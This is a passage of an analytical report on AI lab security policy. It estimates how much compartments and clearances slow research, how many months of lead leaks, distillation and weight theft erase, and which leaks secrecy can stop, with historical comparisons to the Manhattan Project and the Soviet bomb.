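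Waiting for clearances delays research once rather than slowing it continuously. If 30% of researchers have to leave protected work for six months while investigators vet them, then under the square-root assumption the lab runs 16% slower during those months and loses about one month of research. That loss is the same whether the milestone is near or far, so it is equivalent to a steady slowdown of 4% for a lab that would otherwise reach the milestone in 24 months, and 14% for one that would otherwise reach it in 6. A lab could avoid most of the loss by starting the vetting early and letting people keep working until it finishes, but its secrets would be less protected in the meantime.

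### A lab that is short of chips loses less

These calculations assume that researchers' time limits progress, but in many labs the limit may be computing power. If experiments already queue for chips, an approval that arrives during that wait adds no delay. If the lab has more promising experiments than it can run, losing some of the people who propose them also slows research less.

Suppose half of each approval day overlaps with time in the queue, so the cycle grows from 10 days to 10.5. Suppose also that output varies with the fourth root of staff instead of the square root, so losing 20% of researchers reduces output by only about 5%. The combined slowdown then falls from 19% to about 10%.

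But duplicated work does more harm when chips are scarce, because compartments that unknowingly run the same experiment waste the lab's scarcest resource. If 5% of computing time goes on such repeats, the slowdown in this example goes back up to about 14%. Strict separation may also stop teams from sharing machines. Under ISL4, labs should minimize or eliminate shared resources between sensitive compartments, and if that includes clusters of chips, one team can't run its queued jobs on another team's idle machines.

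A lab that is short of chips should therefore worry less about approval times and more about whether someone can see the work in all the compartments. A small group with full access, assigned to spot repeated experiments and connect results, might recover much of the loss, but its members would also know nearly everything a spy would want.

### What the Manhattan Project shows about delay

The project that built the first atomic bombs is the usual precedent for compartmentalized research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir that its leaders made sure each member understood his own part and "that, and nothing more" (reprinted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025). The project succeeded within three years of his taking charge, so compartments don't make difficult research impossible, but we still need to estimate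 how much sooner it might have succeeded without them.

The best-known estimate comes from Leo Szilard, who told a Senate committee in December 1945 that secrecy had delayed the atomic bomb by at least 18 months and that it could have been ready "about the spring of 1944", in the words of an Associated Press report. According to Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard argued that American scientists should have realized by the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but compartmentalization kept them from combining what they knew. British scientists, who could talk freely, worked it out and told the Americans in the middle of 1941.

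About 57 months passed between the autumn of 1940 and the first test in July 1945. If 18 of those were due to secrecy, the slowdown was 32%. But the specific mistake that Szilard described caused a delay of only about nine months, which would make the slowdown 16%.

Both figures are questionable. The mistake happened before Groves took over in September 1942, so it isn't evidence about his compartments. American physicists began withholding results from journals in 1940, but according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, they still shared them with other American researchers in the field. That makes it harder to blame secrecy for what those researchers missed. Szilard called his date a guess, and he wasn't neutral. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, describes him as an outspoken opponent of compartmentalization whom Groves regarded as troublesome at best and possibly an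 enemy agent.

Groves conceded part of the point to a Senate committee in 1946. He said that a scientist does better work the more he knows about his own field and related ones. He acknowledged that by restricting that knowledge, the government was perhaps in some cases reducing a scientist's ability to do his best work, but said military security had to come first. His admission is more persuasive than Szilard's testimony because it went against his own interest, but he did not quantify the loss.

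Two features of the project probably kept its losses down. First, Groves did not apply his rule everywhere. According to the Nuclear Museum, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted that the people designing the bomb hold weekly colloquia and other exchanges, which he considered essential for solving difficult problems. Second, the project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists in the Allied countries, so even a restricted conversation included many of the people best able to contribute. A single AI lab employs a much smaller part of its field.

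The bomb also depended on much more than research. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Huge factories had to produce the uranium and plutonium, and slower research would not necessarily have delayed that work. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is the time spent waiting for data centres, when slower research causes little delay.

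Szilard's example still shows what kind of loss to expect. A compartment may cause no visible harm for years, then keep researchers from making one connection, which delays the lab by nine months. If strict compartments carry a one-in-ten chance of such a mistake, the average delay is 0.9 months, or about 4% of speed for a lab with 24 months to go. Nine out of ten labs would lose nothing and conclude that their compartments were harmless.

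*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project. At that maximum, a fixed budget would fund half as much research. This is best treated as an upper limit on the slowdown, because the estimate measures money instead of time, the underlying costs are poorly quantified, and an AI lab spends much of its budget on chips, which secrecy doesn't make much more expensive.

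By contrast, SIGINT Historian (2022) describes how GCHQ, Britain's post-war signals intelligence agency, relied on vetting and used far fewer internal compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park, so that staff could share knowledge more easily. Particularly sensitive material still had extra protection. This suggests that a lab whose staff have clearances might be able to relax some of its compartments. ISL5 instead adds clearances on top of the strictest compartments, so the lab bears the burdens of both. However, an agency that recruits for a career can probably rely on vetting more safely than a company whose staff regularly leave for competitors.

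### A range for light and heavy measures

The table below combines the main ways secrecy slows research, for a light package of measures (ISL2 and ISL3) and a heavy one (ISL4 and ISL5). The numbers are illustrative judgments, chosen to be consistent with the evidence above. Each cell gives a working value followed by a plausible range.

| Source of the slowdown | Light measures | Heavy measures |
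|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approvals | 2% (1–4%) | 9% (5–17%) |
| Duplicated work and missed ideas | 1.5% (0.5–3%) | 5% (3–10%) |
| Restricted tools and networks | 1% (0.5–2%) | 5% (2–10%) |
| Lost researchers | 0.5% (0–1%) | 11% (5–23%) |
| Combined slowdown (s) | 5% (2–10%) | 27% (14–48%) |

For approvals, the light range corresponds to a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 days in each ten-day cycle, and the heavy range to 0.5 to 2 days. For lost researchers, the heavy range corresponds to losing 10% to 40% of staff, on the square-root assumption. The ends of the combined ranges are unlikely because every cost would have to be at its lowest or highest at once. A lab that is short of chips probably belongs in the lower half of either range, unless its compartments cause many repeated experiments.

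With 24 months to go, light measures would delay the milestone by about 1.3 months and heavy measures by almost nine, using the working value for each. Over the full range of estimates, heavy measures could delay it by about 4 to 22 months. Halving the uncertainty about heavy measures would be much more useful to a lab than getting a precise figure for light ones.

Two adjustments could reduce these figures considerably. The first accounts for the security measures labs already have. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the present security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to level 3 on RAND's general scale. They may still lack the formal compartments of ISL3, because a lab can protect its model weights at a higher level than its insights. But a lab that has some of the light measures is already slowed by them, so its estimate of the remaining research time should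 reflect its present speed, and s should include only the additional slowdown.

The other adjustment is for how much of the lab the measures cover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights are sensitive, and few labs would apply the strictest measures to everyone. If heavy measures covered 30% of the research and light measures covered the rest, the average slowdown would be about 12% instead of 27%. This holds only if the two parts can progress separately. If every new model has to wait for a result from the protected group, the whole lab slows as much as that group does.

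A lab could replace most of these guesses with measurements before it commits to anything. It could put one project under ISL4 rules for three months, record how long each request takes, and compare the number of experiments the team finishes with its earlier rate. The lab would learn fairly quickly how much approvals and restricted tools slow the work. It would learn little about missed ideas, which may not come to light for years, or about the researchers who would resign if the rules became permanent.

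## Estimate how many months of lead leaks would erase

Secrecy can't save more lead than leaks would take, so the next input is the leakage loss, K. Estimating K requires a comparison with a world without leaks, which nobody can observe. The estimate therefore starts with the present gap between American and Chinese models, which is measurable.

### The gap today

The usual way to measure the gap between Chinese and American models is to count the months between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model that did as well. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

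More recent measurements mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Open models are a reasonable substitute for Chinese ones because the best are largely Chinese, although Chinese labs also keep some of their best models closed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026.

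The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimates a model's ability from which questions the model gets right and how hard those questions are. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of only two months. Some of CAISI's tests used unpublished questions, which a developer can't easily prepare a model for. CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cyber skills.

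The milestone is AI that can do AI research, and the average gap may understate the gap in the skills needed for that. Chinese models are nearly level in competition mathematics but much further behind in some kinds of programming. On a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 42%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, had scored 60%.

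In July 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, and many people concluded that the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad comparison of text models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

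Other tests gave a less dramatic picture. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, another blogger, scaling01, prefers to compare trend lines instead of single releases, but accepts that this can hide a real break in the trend. The trend seems the better guide for estimating K, because K depends on the gap at a milestone that may be years away.

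Counting the months between releases can also misstate the lead, which is the time a rival will need to reach the current American level. The count gives the time since American models were at the current Chinese level, and the two differ when progress is uneven. Open models' four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rival would need about seven months to gain 8 points. That is a reasonable working value for the present gap, and it agrees with the longer-run average.

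### Unreleased models and past leaks

All of these figures compare released models, but the lead depends on what each lab has internally. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research gives two examples of models held back before release in a post on what insiders know (*How useful is the information you get*). OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, the first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed labs to release models sooner.

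To correct for this, add the time the leader holds a model back and subtract the time the rival does:

internal gap = released gap + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

If the American lab holds its models for three months before releasing them and the Chinese lab for one, a seven-month gap between their released models means a nine-month gap between their internal ones. This correction could grow as the milestone approaches. Shlegeris expects a lab that has pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research, to feel less pressure to release.

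It is harder to correct for past leaks, which have already narrowed the gap. If Chinese labs could keep pace entirely on their own, the gap would stay at seven months with or without leaks, and K would be close to zero. Now suppose that without leaks they would fall another half a month behind every month, and that leaks currently make up the difference. The gap would still stay at seven months, but K would be 12 over the next 24 months. We can't tell these cases apart from the observed gap alone. Export controls on chips complicate the estimate further, since they may be widening the gap while leaks narrow it.

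Anthropic has made the most direct published estimate of the lead with fewer leaks. In May 2026, it described American models as at least several months ahead, and thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation attacks and the evasion of chip controls. That would be 5 to 17 months more than the present gap of seven months.

This gain is probably larger than K, because much of it would come from chips. Anthropic considers computing power the main limit on Chinese labs. But its estimate doesn't cover stolen insights or model weights. Anthropic also has an interest in the policies it was recommending, since its models are among those that competitors distil. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a later and much lower forecast. It puts the possible lag at up to nine months under chip controls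 and a crackdown on distillation, only two months more than the average since 2023.

These estimates are too far apart to determine K, and neither separates the effect of leaks from that of chips. The alternative is to estimate the losses from leaked insights, distillation and stolen weights separately.

### Convert an insight into months

If an insight reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of c, and progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by a factor of g each year, then

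months = 12 × ln(c)/ln(g)

Recent growth rates make g about 3 if only algorithms improve, and about 15 if training compute also grows fivefold a year.

| Compute saving from the insight | Months, if only algorithms improve (g = 3) | Months, if compute also grows fivefold (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 5 times | 17.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 times | 25.2 | 10.2 |

The choice of column depends on how a rival without the insight could make up for it. If the rival's computing power is growing as fast as the leader's, it needs about three months of ordinary growth to offset a twofold saving. If its compute doubles each year, g is 6 and it needs 4.6 months. If it can't get more chips, it has to find other algorithmic improvements, which takes more than seven months. The same secret is therefore worth more to a rival that is short of chips.

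*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. It uses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on its training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the paper's three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 per year. At that rate, a twofold saving would be worth 6.6 months of lead if only algorithms improve, or 2.9 months if compute also grows fivefold a year.

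The new rate barely changes the table, but it is an average over very uneven progress. In the main regression, all of the gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. The value of an insight in any given year could therefore be far from these figures.

The estimate depends on how far the rival's methods would be behind the leader's at the milestone, with leaks and without them. It would also be wrong to convert each of the leader's insights into months and add them up, because the rival would discover many of them before the milestone anyway. An insight that both sides have by then gives neither an advantage, although having it earlier may have helped the rival's other research.

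### How far behind a rival's methods would be

Models improve through greater computing power as well as better methods, so an eight-month gap in methods doesn't put a rival eight months behind overall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. If they are right, stealing all of the leader's methods would give a rival only a small part of what it needs to catch up.

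The study's figure probably understates what secrets are worth. The study distinguishes "secret sauce", a developer's own lasting advantage, from progress that the whole industry shares. But once a secret leaks and everyone uses it, it counts as shared progress. The study can therefore show how much advantage developers still had, but not how much they would have had if their earlier secrets had never spread.

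To allow for this, we can count both kinds of progress. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They measure the improvement in log-odds, a scale that suits test scores because it doesn't run out at 100%. Extra compute contributed 2.9 units, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own advantages 0.3. Methods of both kinds therefore supplied 1.0 of the 3.9 units, or 26%. (GPT-4.5 also lost 1.3 units because it used compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models.)

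OpenAI released GPT-4 months before Llama 2, so Llama 2 was not really the frontier in 2023. Training compute grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, compared with nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2. With a 190-fold increase, compute would contribute 1.8 units. There would be no developer's advantage to count, because OpenAI made both models. Shared progress would supply the remaining 0.7 of 2.5 units, or 28%. Both comparisons suggest that about a quarter of frontier progress comes from methods.

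The growth rates in the conversion table imply a higher share. If algorithms contribute a factor of 3 to a total of 15, they supply ln(3)/ln(15), or 41%, of progress. The share may also have risen since the data ended. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not measure the extra computation these models use while answering, and reasoning was probably the most valuable insight of the period. Epoch AI mentions reasoning as a possible exception to the rule that a single innovation rarely makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

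The same regression gives a rough comparison of American and Chinese methods. It implies that Anthropic got about 8.7 times as much from each unit of compute as small developers did, Alibaba's Qwen team 7.0 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. At combined growth rates, Anthropic's advantage is worth only about one month over Alibaba but about six over DeepSeek. This is weak evidence, because the figure for Anthropic is so imprecise that it might not differ from a small developer's. The regression also can't show how much the Chinese teams owed to leaks.

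The next input is how many months sooner a rival gets the leader's methods because of leaks. Take reasoning models as an example. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 and announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 therefore came about 14 months after OpenAI had the method and four months after the announcement. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, even for a lab that knows exactly what to do. If the full method had leaked in November 2023, R1 might therefore have arrived about 11 months earlier.

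That case also suggests that important secrets don't always leak quickly. If DeepSeek had known the method early, it would presumably have released a reasoning model sooner. Epoch notes that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy other labs' results.

Other evidence suggests that a lot does leak. Shlegeris asked how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job inside a frontier lab, and guessed 2.5 months. Lab employees gave a similar median answer. Researchers at these labs also occasionally tell him, unprompted, what seem to be important company secrets.

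The 2.5 months can't serve directly as K because Shlegeris was judging how useful the information is for making AI safe. Shlegeris considered algorithms the least important kind of information for that purpose, but a rival might want them most. An employee also learns only some of one company's secrets. And Shlegeris already hears a lot of gossip, so a less well-connected rival would gain more from the same access. The estimate is mainly evidence that people on the edge of the labs' social circle are not very far behind.

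Suppose leaks give the rival the leader's methods eight months earlier on average. This is less than the 11 months in the reasoning example because some insights don't leak, or leak late. If methods supply a quarter of all progress, the leader loses 8 × 0.25 = 2 months of lead. If the rival gets the methods only three months earlier and they supply 10% of progress, the leader loses 0.3 months. With 12 months and 40%, it loses 4.8 months.

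### Distillation may be worth more than stolen methods

Epoch AI separates three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up: inventing its own methods, replicating other labs' methods, and distillation, which means training on the outputs of other labs' models. The first would continue even if every leak stopped. Epoch doubts that replication helps labs with less compute enough to offset a tenfold gap, partly because the labs with more compute copy them too. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how they stay close, and guesses with low confidence that it reduces the compute they need by a factor of several, but less than ten.

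The evidence for that guess is thin. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones. They seem to be several times smaller and only slightly worse on many tests, though they often fall further behind on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

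A rival doesn't need an enormous amount of data to do this. Epoch calculates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to distill R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

At the combined growth rate, a compute saving of three to six times is worth 5 to 8 months. But a rival that lost access to American outputs would find substitutes, a point made in the Zyphra argument about distillation. If distillation saves four times the compute, worth about 6 months, and substitutes replace two thirds of that benefit, the leader loses 2 months. If substitutes replace 90% of a 5-month benefit, the leader loses half a month. If they replace only a third of an 8-month benefit, the leader loses a little over 5 months.

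Distillation also makes Chinese labs' methods look more advanced than they are. Shlegeris points out that open models probably owe part of their performance to distilled data, so the capability gap understates the gap in algorithms. A rival that could no longer distil might therefore fall further behind than its recent results suggest, which is a reason not to assume that substitutes would replace the whole benefit of distillation.

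### Stolen weights help a close rival less

A rival that steals the leader's model weights gains, at most, the difference between that model and its own. If the rival is seven months behind and needs a month to copy the weights and get the model running, it gains six months. If it is two months behind, it gains one, which it may not consider worth the risk of being caught. A rival further behind gains more in principle, but may not have enough chips to make good use of the model.

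The gain also fades if the theft happens early, because the stolen model becomes outdated. The rival could use it to generate training data without an outside company limiting its access, but most of the advantage would probably be gone by a milestone two years later. Thefts close to the milestone therefore matter most.

In the working estimate, such a theft has a 15% chance of happening and would erase six months of lead, for an expected loss of 0.9 months. If the leader keeps its best models internal and is actually nine months ahead, a theft would erase eight months. At a 40% chance of theft, the expected loss would be 3.2 months. These probabilities are illustrative, and a lab with good information about attempted intrusions should replace them with its own.

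### A check against the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project is one of the few cases in which historians have estimated how much time espionage saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the history of the project by David Holloway, who estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By his estimate, espionage saved about two to three years.

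Without spies, the American lead would have been six or seven years, so espionage erased between 33% and 43% of it. If leaks have erased the same share of the AI lead, the present seven-month gap would have been 10.5 to 12.3 months without them, so leaks have erased 3.5 to 5.3 months. The working estimates for insights and distillation add up to 4 months, which is within this range.

Holloway's figure seems to be a judgment rather than the result of a detailed model. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists repeatedly checked everything they received, which may have taken as long as the spying saved. Even if so, the stolen designs reduced the risk of an expensive failure. An AI lab would also have to test a stolen technique before using it in a large training run, but it could often do so in a small experiment.

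The Soviet project also had unusually good information. Its spies provided about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which helped convince Soviet leaders that the design was genuine. The United States also published an official account of its project, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide, so better security could not have protected some of what they learned.

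The Soviet Union's shortage of good uranium ore supports a higher estimate for AI. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality ore, and the low-quality ore left to the Soviet Union made a simple uranium bomb slow and expensive to build. The stolen plutonium design offered a way around the shortage. A Chinese lab short of chips would benefit similarly from any method that saves compute, as the left-hand column of the conversion table suggests.

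The main reason to expect a lower figure for AI is that the bomb was a fixed target. Once the Soviet Union had a working design, further improvements in American weapons didn't matter. A stolen AI technique, however, loses value as the leader finds better ones.

### A range for K

The table combines the estimates for a leader with 24 months to go. The figures are illustrative and refer to its lead over the nearest Chinese lab.

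| Source of the loss | Low | Working value | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked insights | 0.3 months | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |
| Distillation | 0.5 months | 2.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Theft of weights | 0.2 months | 0.9 months | 3.2 months |
| Leakage loss (K) | 1 month | 5 months | 13 months |

The low figure for theft assumes a 5% chance of losing three months. The theft estimates start from the gap that remains after other leaks, so adding the rows doesn't count the stolen lead twice. Insights and distillation may overlap somewhat, since a lab can sometimes work out a method from a model's outputs.

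A K of 2 to 10 months is more plausible than either end of the range, which would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. K depends most on what the rival would do without leaks. If Chinese labs could easily replace distilled data and find the leader's methods on their own a few months later, K is probably 1 or 2 months, however much they copy now.

A lab should choose a follower share that matches its estimate of how much lead leaks would erase. In the working case, insights and distillation together erase 4 months of lead over 24, so they supply about a sixth of the rival's speed, for a follower share of about 0.17. The AI Futures Project's guesses implied a share of about 0.5. Anyone who prefers that figure should also assume that continuing leaks would erase about 12 months of lead over the same period, more than the high estimates for insights and distillation combined.

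K is smaller when the milestone is closer, but not necessarily in proportion. In the steady-flow model, the rival would fall further behind every month without leaks, so halving the remaining time halves the loss from insights and distillation. If the rival would rediscover each method after a fixed delay of less than a year, that loss stops growing once the delay has passed. The risk of theft may not fall much, since the model nearest the milestone is the one most worth stealing. In the working case, K is therefore between 3 and 5 months with 12 months to go, and probably 2 or 3 months with 6 months to go.

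## Estimate what share of the leaks secrecy can stop

Tighter security prevents only part of the loss from leaks. Compartments and clearances control what employees know, but a rival can also learn from the product or from a supplier. To estimate the preventable share, p, a lab can split the total loss into shares by route, estimate how much of each share the measures would prevent, and add up those amounts.

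Information leaks from a lab mainly through publications, casual talk, staff who change jobs, product features that outsiders can see, distillation through paid access, hacking, and insiders who work for a rival. Nobody seems to have measured how much lead each route erases, but RAND's study, some court cases and a published forecast suggest which routes secrecy can close.

### Which secrets a lab can keep

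Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect and how long it stays valuable. They don't assign each kind of insight its own defence, because one insight often exists in several forms. Four of the properties matter most for p.

| Property | Secrecy works better if | Secrecy works worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The insight is a pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code | Someone can explain it in a few sentences |
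| Access | One small team needs it | Engineers across the lab use it |
| Observability | It leaves no trace in the product | Users can notice it and work out the method |
| Shelf life | The rival would need years to find it | The rival would find it within weeks |

The properties often conflict. A training trick may be invisible from outside but short enough for one person to memorize, so a lab could hide it from customers and still lose it when an employee leaves.

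### Staff who change jobs

Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads when they move between companies and countries. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A departing researcher doesn't need to copy any files and may not realize that some useful know-how is proprietary.

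The law stops little of this. After eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, xAI sued, alleging that OpenAI had poached staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the case for a second time in June 2026, without letting xAI amend it again. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. An employer can therefore learn a lot from ordinary conversation without much legal risk.

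Compartments reduce what each departing researcher knows. How much this helps depends on how many people leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers all know a lab's secrets and 3% of them join the rival each year. At least one will almost certainly go, and the rival could then learn everything. If the lab divides the researchers into ten compartments of 20, each compartment has a 46% chance of losing someone to the rival, so on average the rival could learn a little under half of the secrets.

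If 15% join the rival each year, that chance rises to 96%, and compartments make almost no difference. The rate of direct moves from American labs to a particular Chinese lab is probably closer to the lower figure, but a researcher may also take a secret to another American lab, where it can leak again.

Clearances stop fewer of these leaks than compartments do, because a researcher can pass every check, work honestly for three years and then accept a better offer. Vetting might keep out some people who already plan to join a rival, but Toner warns that state employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff intensively. She wants the law clarified so that labs can identify particular people who shouldn't have access without driving away the foreign researchers American AI depends on.

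Light measures (ISL2 and ISL3) would plausibly stop about 15% of the loss from staff moves, and heavy measures (ISL4 and ISL5) about 45%. Even under heavy measures, departing staff still know whatever they needed to know for their own work.

### Publications, talk and visible features

Labs have already stopped publishing most of their important methods, so a stricter rule on papers wouldn't prevent many more leaks. Casual talk is harder to control. Intelligence officers use elicitation, drawing out information through a conversation that seems innocent. AI researchers may be especially vulnerable because their field values open discussion, and they don't always know which technical details their employer considers secret.

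Training helps people recognize these conversations, and compartments limit what they can give away by mistake. Competitors can still learn from the product by studying its answers, speed and price. Light measures might therefore stop 15% of the loss from publications, talk and visible features, and heavy measures might stop 35%.

### Distillation through paid access

Compartments and clearances stop none of the loss from distillation, because the rival gets the outputs through customer accounts. How much this limits p depends on how much distillation matters. Toner thinks it clearly helps Chinese labs, but doubts that it is the only or even the main reason they keep up. Distillation can't copy a whole model, and mostly lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including theft by other routes and Chinese innovation.

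A lab can fight distillation by monitoring accounts and blocking suspicious ones. This doesn't slow research much, but it will sometimes block legitimate customers. American labs already share some information about these attacks, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of breaking antitrust law. Clearer government guidance might let them cooperate more. The benefit would be separate from what a lab gains by restricting its researchers, so it shouldn't count as a reason for compartments.

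### Hacking and recruited insiders

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study of model weights and added six that matter specifically for insights, including former employees, elicitation, and surveillance from inside or outside the building.

Experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These attacks usually succeed because the lab made a mistake, so relatively light measures can prevent many of them. Compartments also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In a lab without compartments, someone might paste a training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read, and a hacker then needs only one of their accounts to steal it. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server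 in one compartment still can't read the files in another.

A lab's internal compartments can't protect material it shares with suppliers, which may not have the same protection. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of that data would probably be useful for training advanced models.

A successful theft can be crude. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, stole AI files by copying them into a notes application. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages over about 11 months, mostly about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge later threw out the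 espionage counts but upheld those for theft of trade secrets, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". ISL3 measures seem well suited to stopping a theft like this, because they include software that looks for unusual behaviour by employees and for sensitive files leaving the network.

It is much less clear that this theft erased any lead. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If so, preventing the theft would have preserved no lead. The number of stolen documents is therefore a poor guide to how much lead security saves.

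The punishment may not deter many people either. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In a more recent case, an employee allegedly tried to learn things outside his own job. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room, where executives often discussed confidential research. OpenAI staff found the device about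 two days after it was installed. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that the room had no security camera at the time and that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The charge remains unproven. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to a defence motion, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. But whoever planted the recorder got around the rule limiting who could attend meetings in that room. Such a rule needs physical enforcement, and RAND's framework doesn't ban outside devices from secure research areas until ISL4.

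Light measures might stop 40% of the loss from hacking and recruited insiders, and heavy ones 80%. The 40% reflects RAND's judgment that ISL3 can stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the leading state agencies. The 80% is probably optimistic for a lab that is a top priority for a state, since RAND says only that ISL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

### How likely a lab is to have a spy

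The best-known attempt to quantify the insider problem is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Its test considers the ten most useful kilobytes of a lab's information from the past month, and the lab fails if an attacker gets more than one of them. A kilobyte is about 150 words, so leaking a single paragraph could be enough to fail. Stealing a frontier model's weights would require moving about two terabytes, or two billion times as much data.

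Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at a leading American lab had broad access to its insights, and that roughly 0.5% of them were leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He thought this roughly matched the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. He expected access to grow to about 2,000 people through 2026, then fall to 200 and later 100 during 2027, as the lab restricted its staff and AI did more of the research. He also expected the share of compromised people to rise to 1%.

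If each of n people has the same independent chance q of being compromised, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| People with access (n) | Chance that each is compromised (q) | Average number compromised | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |

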